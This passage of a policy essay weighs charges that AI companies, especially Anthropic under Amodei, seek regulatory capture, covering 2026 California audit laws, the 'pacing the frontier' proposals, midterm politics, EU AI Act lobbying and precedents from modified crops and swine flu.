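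OpenAI supported both bills, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because they would add to a patchwork of standards, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Critics who treat a company's support as proof of regulatory capture would have to explain what OpenAI gains, and one possible answer is help in court. If someone sues a developer for harm, an audit under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so a rich company could buy some protection that a start-up can't afford. That advantage is modest compared with an earlier version of the bill, which would have given certified developers a proper legal defence.

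| Law or bill | Who carries the main burden | Who largely escapes it | Some known positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Developers of models costing over $100 million | Start-ups and most people who adapt open models | OpenAI, Google and Meta against |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Frontier developers earning over $500 million a year | Start-ups | Anthropic for |
| HB 286, Utah, 2026 | Frontier developers earning at least $500 million a year | Start-ups | The White House against |
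| SB 813 and AB 1405, California, 2026 | Auditors | Developers, who can decline an audit | OpenAI for, Business Software Alliance against |

Under the simple account of regulatory capture, the rules would be bearable for large companies but not for small rivals. None of the bills in the table fits this account well, though a start-up would take on the duties if it grew into a serious competitor. OpenAI's support for the audit laws is still weak evidence of good intentions, because the company gave up almost nothing by supporting them. Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered experts to consider placing auditors inside frontier developers and creating a government-verified "kill switch". A company's position on making these measures compulsory would be stronger evidence of its intentions.

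### "We must slow the pace"

Until 2026, Anthropic mostly asked for transparency rules. Amodei explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that these had felt like all that was possible while AI looked mundane to most policymakers. In June he asked for mandatory tests, and Axios predicted in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that people would accuse him of locking in Anthropic's dominance or using frightening scenarios as marketing.

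In September, after the Hugging Face break-in, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for companies to slow the improvement of their models. He wanted independent evaluators inside the companies, coordination between developers in democratic countries, and eventually an understanding with China. Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed him, though Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither endorsed the whole plan.

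Commentators with very different politics used the word "cartel", which means a group of competitors that agree to limit what they produce. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that the plan would burden newcomers and enrich Anthropic, even if Amodei has some benevolent intentions. Its argument leads to less public regulation. Hanley and Rao (2026), who oppose monopoly and write from the other side of politics, call the industry's request for an exemption from competition law "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Karpf doesn't think the industry should police itself, and this argument leads to stronger public regulation.

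The word "cartel" describes part of the plan quite accurately. Rival companies that agree to slow down are limiting output, whatever their reasons, and someone outside the industry ought to set the terms.

Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) makes the argument more exactly. It says that Anthropic accepts evaluators voluntarily and then asks governments to impose them on competitors, which is a classic way to raise rivals' costs. In Yandle's terms, this makes Amodei both the Baptist and the bootlegger. But any company that can train a frontier model can easily afford an evaluator's wages. The real burden is exposure, which Anthropic would face too. Il Foglio's objection to Amodei's forecast is stronger. He predicted that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage,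 but he didn't show how he reached those figures. Readers can reasonably ask for his reasoning without suspecting his motives.

PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026) presents Amodei's essay as the return of a Biden administration plan to limit AI to two or three big companies under government control. The evidence for that plan is the investor Marc Andreessen's account of what officials told him in private meetings. Even if he remembers the meetings correctly, those officials had left office, and the column gives no evidence that they had anything to do with Amodei's proposal.

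President Trump rejected the slowdown for another reason. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Someone who thought AI's power was hype would have no reason to say that. China's state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to preserve American monopoly. So competition between the two countries was enough reason for Washington to refuse, even without the charge of hype.

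On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies instead signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which relies on internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary and not enforceable in court. *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, contrasts this preference for self-regulation with the laws Newsom was signing in the same days. The accord is an odd response to public distrust, since it works only if the companies keep their word.

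### After the midterm elections

In November 2026 Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. In one exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and voters approved more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). This is good evidence of anger about AI, but the poll question combined AI with data centres. Somebody whose electricity bill has risen because of a data centre may have no opinion about AI companies' safety claims.

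The election quickly affected the main federal bill. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had published a draft that would have suspended state AI laws for three years. A safety group said it did too little about the dangers, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would have barred states from adding their own duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that lets stricter state laws survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that it would also require audits of AI systems that help to build their successors, and that Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes. Between July and November, Trahan's party had won a majority, so she no longer needed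 as many Republican votes in the House, but nobody had refuted the charge of hype.

At the end of the month Anthropic said it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for federal legislation, including mandatory tests by the government or testers it licenses, and a power to stop companies from training or using a model that poses an unacceptable risk. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Amodei warned that big technology companies shouldn't be trusted to regulate themselves, so the head of an AI company was now citing distrust of his own industry as a reason for laws.

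Brivael Le Pogam, a start-up founder quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), replied that rules for firms with large legal teams let those firms write the rules and keep out newcomers. He also asked who would oversee officials with the power to switch AI off, which is a good question regardless of anyone's motives.

Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) went much further, claiming that Anthropic, its investors, its founders and people close to them directly control all the institutions Amodei wants to rely on. Some of the ties are real. Anthropic's president, for example, is married to Open Philanthropy's former chief executive. Such ties are a good reason to keep particular evaluators away from particular companies. But friendship and shared donors don't amount to control, and according to Hot Air's own summary of the plan, the government would choose the testers.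 A rule like California's, which disqualifies auditors with a conflict of interest, would deal with most of the problem.

Some of Amodei's requests are hard to reconcile with a plan to capture regulators. He wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in many areas, and companies to remain liable for negligence even when they obey the rules, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). A company that wanted comfortable rules would normally ask for a single national standard and protection from lawsuits. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, wants a single standard. Its head, Matt Schruers, argues that differing state laws are hardest on small businesses, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

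The proposal most likely to affect competition is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer can use a much more capable model to improve the next one. Whether this would protect Anthropic's lead depends on which models it covers. Suppose Anthropic is 90 days ahead of a rival. If a 75-day wait applied only to models that beat everyone else's, Anthropic would wait while the rival kept working, and could lose most of its lead. If it applied to any big improvement on a company's own last model, both would wait and Anthropic would keep its lead. Anthropic's own trial, a 14-day wait, covers models that advance the frontier, so it resembles the first version and handicaps the leader. People who suspect a cartel could learn more from which version Anthropic's lobbyists support in 2027.

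Many people on the safety side think the plan is too weak. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi argues that even the best practices Anthropic wants others to copy are woefully inadequate, and that Anthropic's progress encourages others to race.

### A European comparison

Europe's experience suggests that rules on large models would have met strong resistance in America even without Sacks. In November 2023, late in the negotiations over the EU's AI Act, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead of binding duties for developers of general-purpose models. France had a promising developer, Mistral, whose advisers and shareholders included the country's former digital minister, Cédric O. The three governments mainly worried that Europe would fall behind America, much as Americans worry about falling behind China.

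OpenAI had also lobbied for lighter treatment. In 2022 it told European officials that its general-purpose systems shouldn't count as high-risk, according to documents obtained by *Time*. Altman later toured the world calling for regulation. He wanted some kinds of rules and not others, which is consistent with self-interest but doesn't fit a plan to frighten governments into regulating as much as possible. The final law kept binding duties, with the strictest for models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations, and exempted many open models from some paperwork. As in California, the complaint about open models changed the text more than any argument about whether the danger was real.

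### Modified crops and a "false pandemic"

Distrust has produced strict rules before, even for products that turned out to be about as safe as the alternatives. In March 1996 the British government, which had insisted for years that beef was safe, admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people. Later that year, genetically modified soybeans began to arrive in Europe. Monsanto, the American company that developed them, ran reassuring advertisements in British newspapers in 1998, but a leaked memo by its pollster that autumn described a continuing collapse in public support.

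The EU approved no new modified crops between late 1998 and 2004, and then required companies to label and trace them. In 2010 the European Commission summed up 25 years of research it had funded and concluded that modified crops were not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred ones. A false assurance about beef had helped bring strict rules on soybeans. A careful AI developer could similarly face severe rules because a careless one misled people about an accident.

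The comparison fails in other ways. People who distrusted Monsanto wanted more rules because the company said its product was safe, whereas people who distrust Anthropic may want fewer because it says AI is dangerous. Europeans could also refuse modified food without giving up much, and modified crops, unlike AI, can't break into another company's computers.

The swine flu pandemic of 2009 is a better precedent for the charge of hype. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic, governments ordered large quantities of vaccine, and the virus proved milder than many had feared. Wolfgang Wodarg, a German doctor and politician at the Council of Europe, called it a false pandemic promoted by drug companies. In June 2010 an investigation in the *British Medical Journal* found that experts who had helped write the WHO's guidance on pandemics had taken money from companies that made flu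 drugs and vaccines, and that the WHO hadn't disclosed this.

In 2011 an independent committee reported no evidence of commercial influence on the decisions, though it criticised the WHO's secrecy about its advisers. Later estimates put deaths in the first year at between about 150,000 and 575,000. So the strict charge failed, but the complaint about undisclosed payments was justified. The WHO now publishes the names of the experts who advise it on emergencies. American lawmakers could respond similarly to suspicions about AI evaluators by requiring the evaluators to disclose who pays them, without first deciding whether Amodei is sincere.

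Unlike AI companies, the vaccine makers hadn't issued the warning themselves. Within a few years, researchers could also estimate the deaths, so people who had argued about the danger had a figure to argue from. Nobody will be able to count the victims of an AI catastrophe that a law prevented, and someone who always thought the danger was hype could take the absence of a catastrophe as proof.
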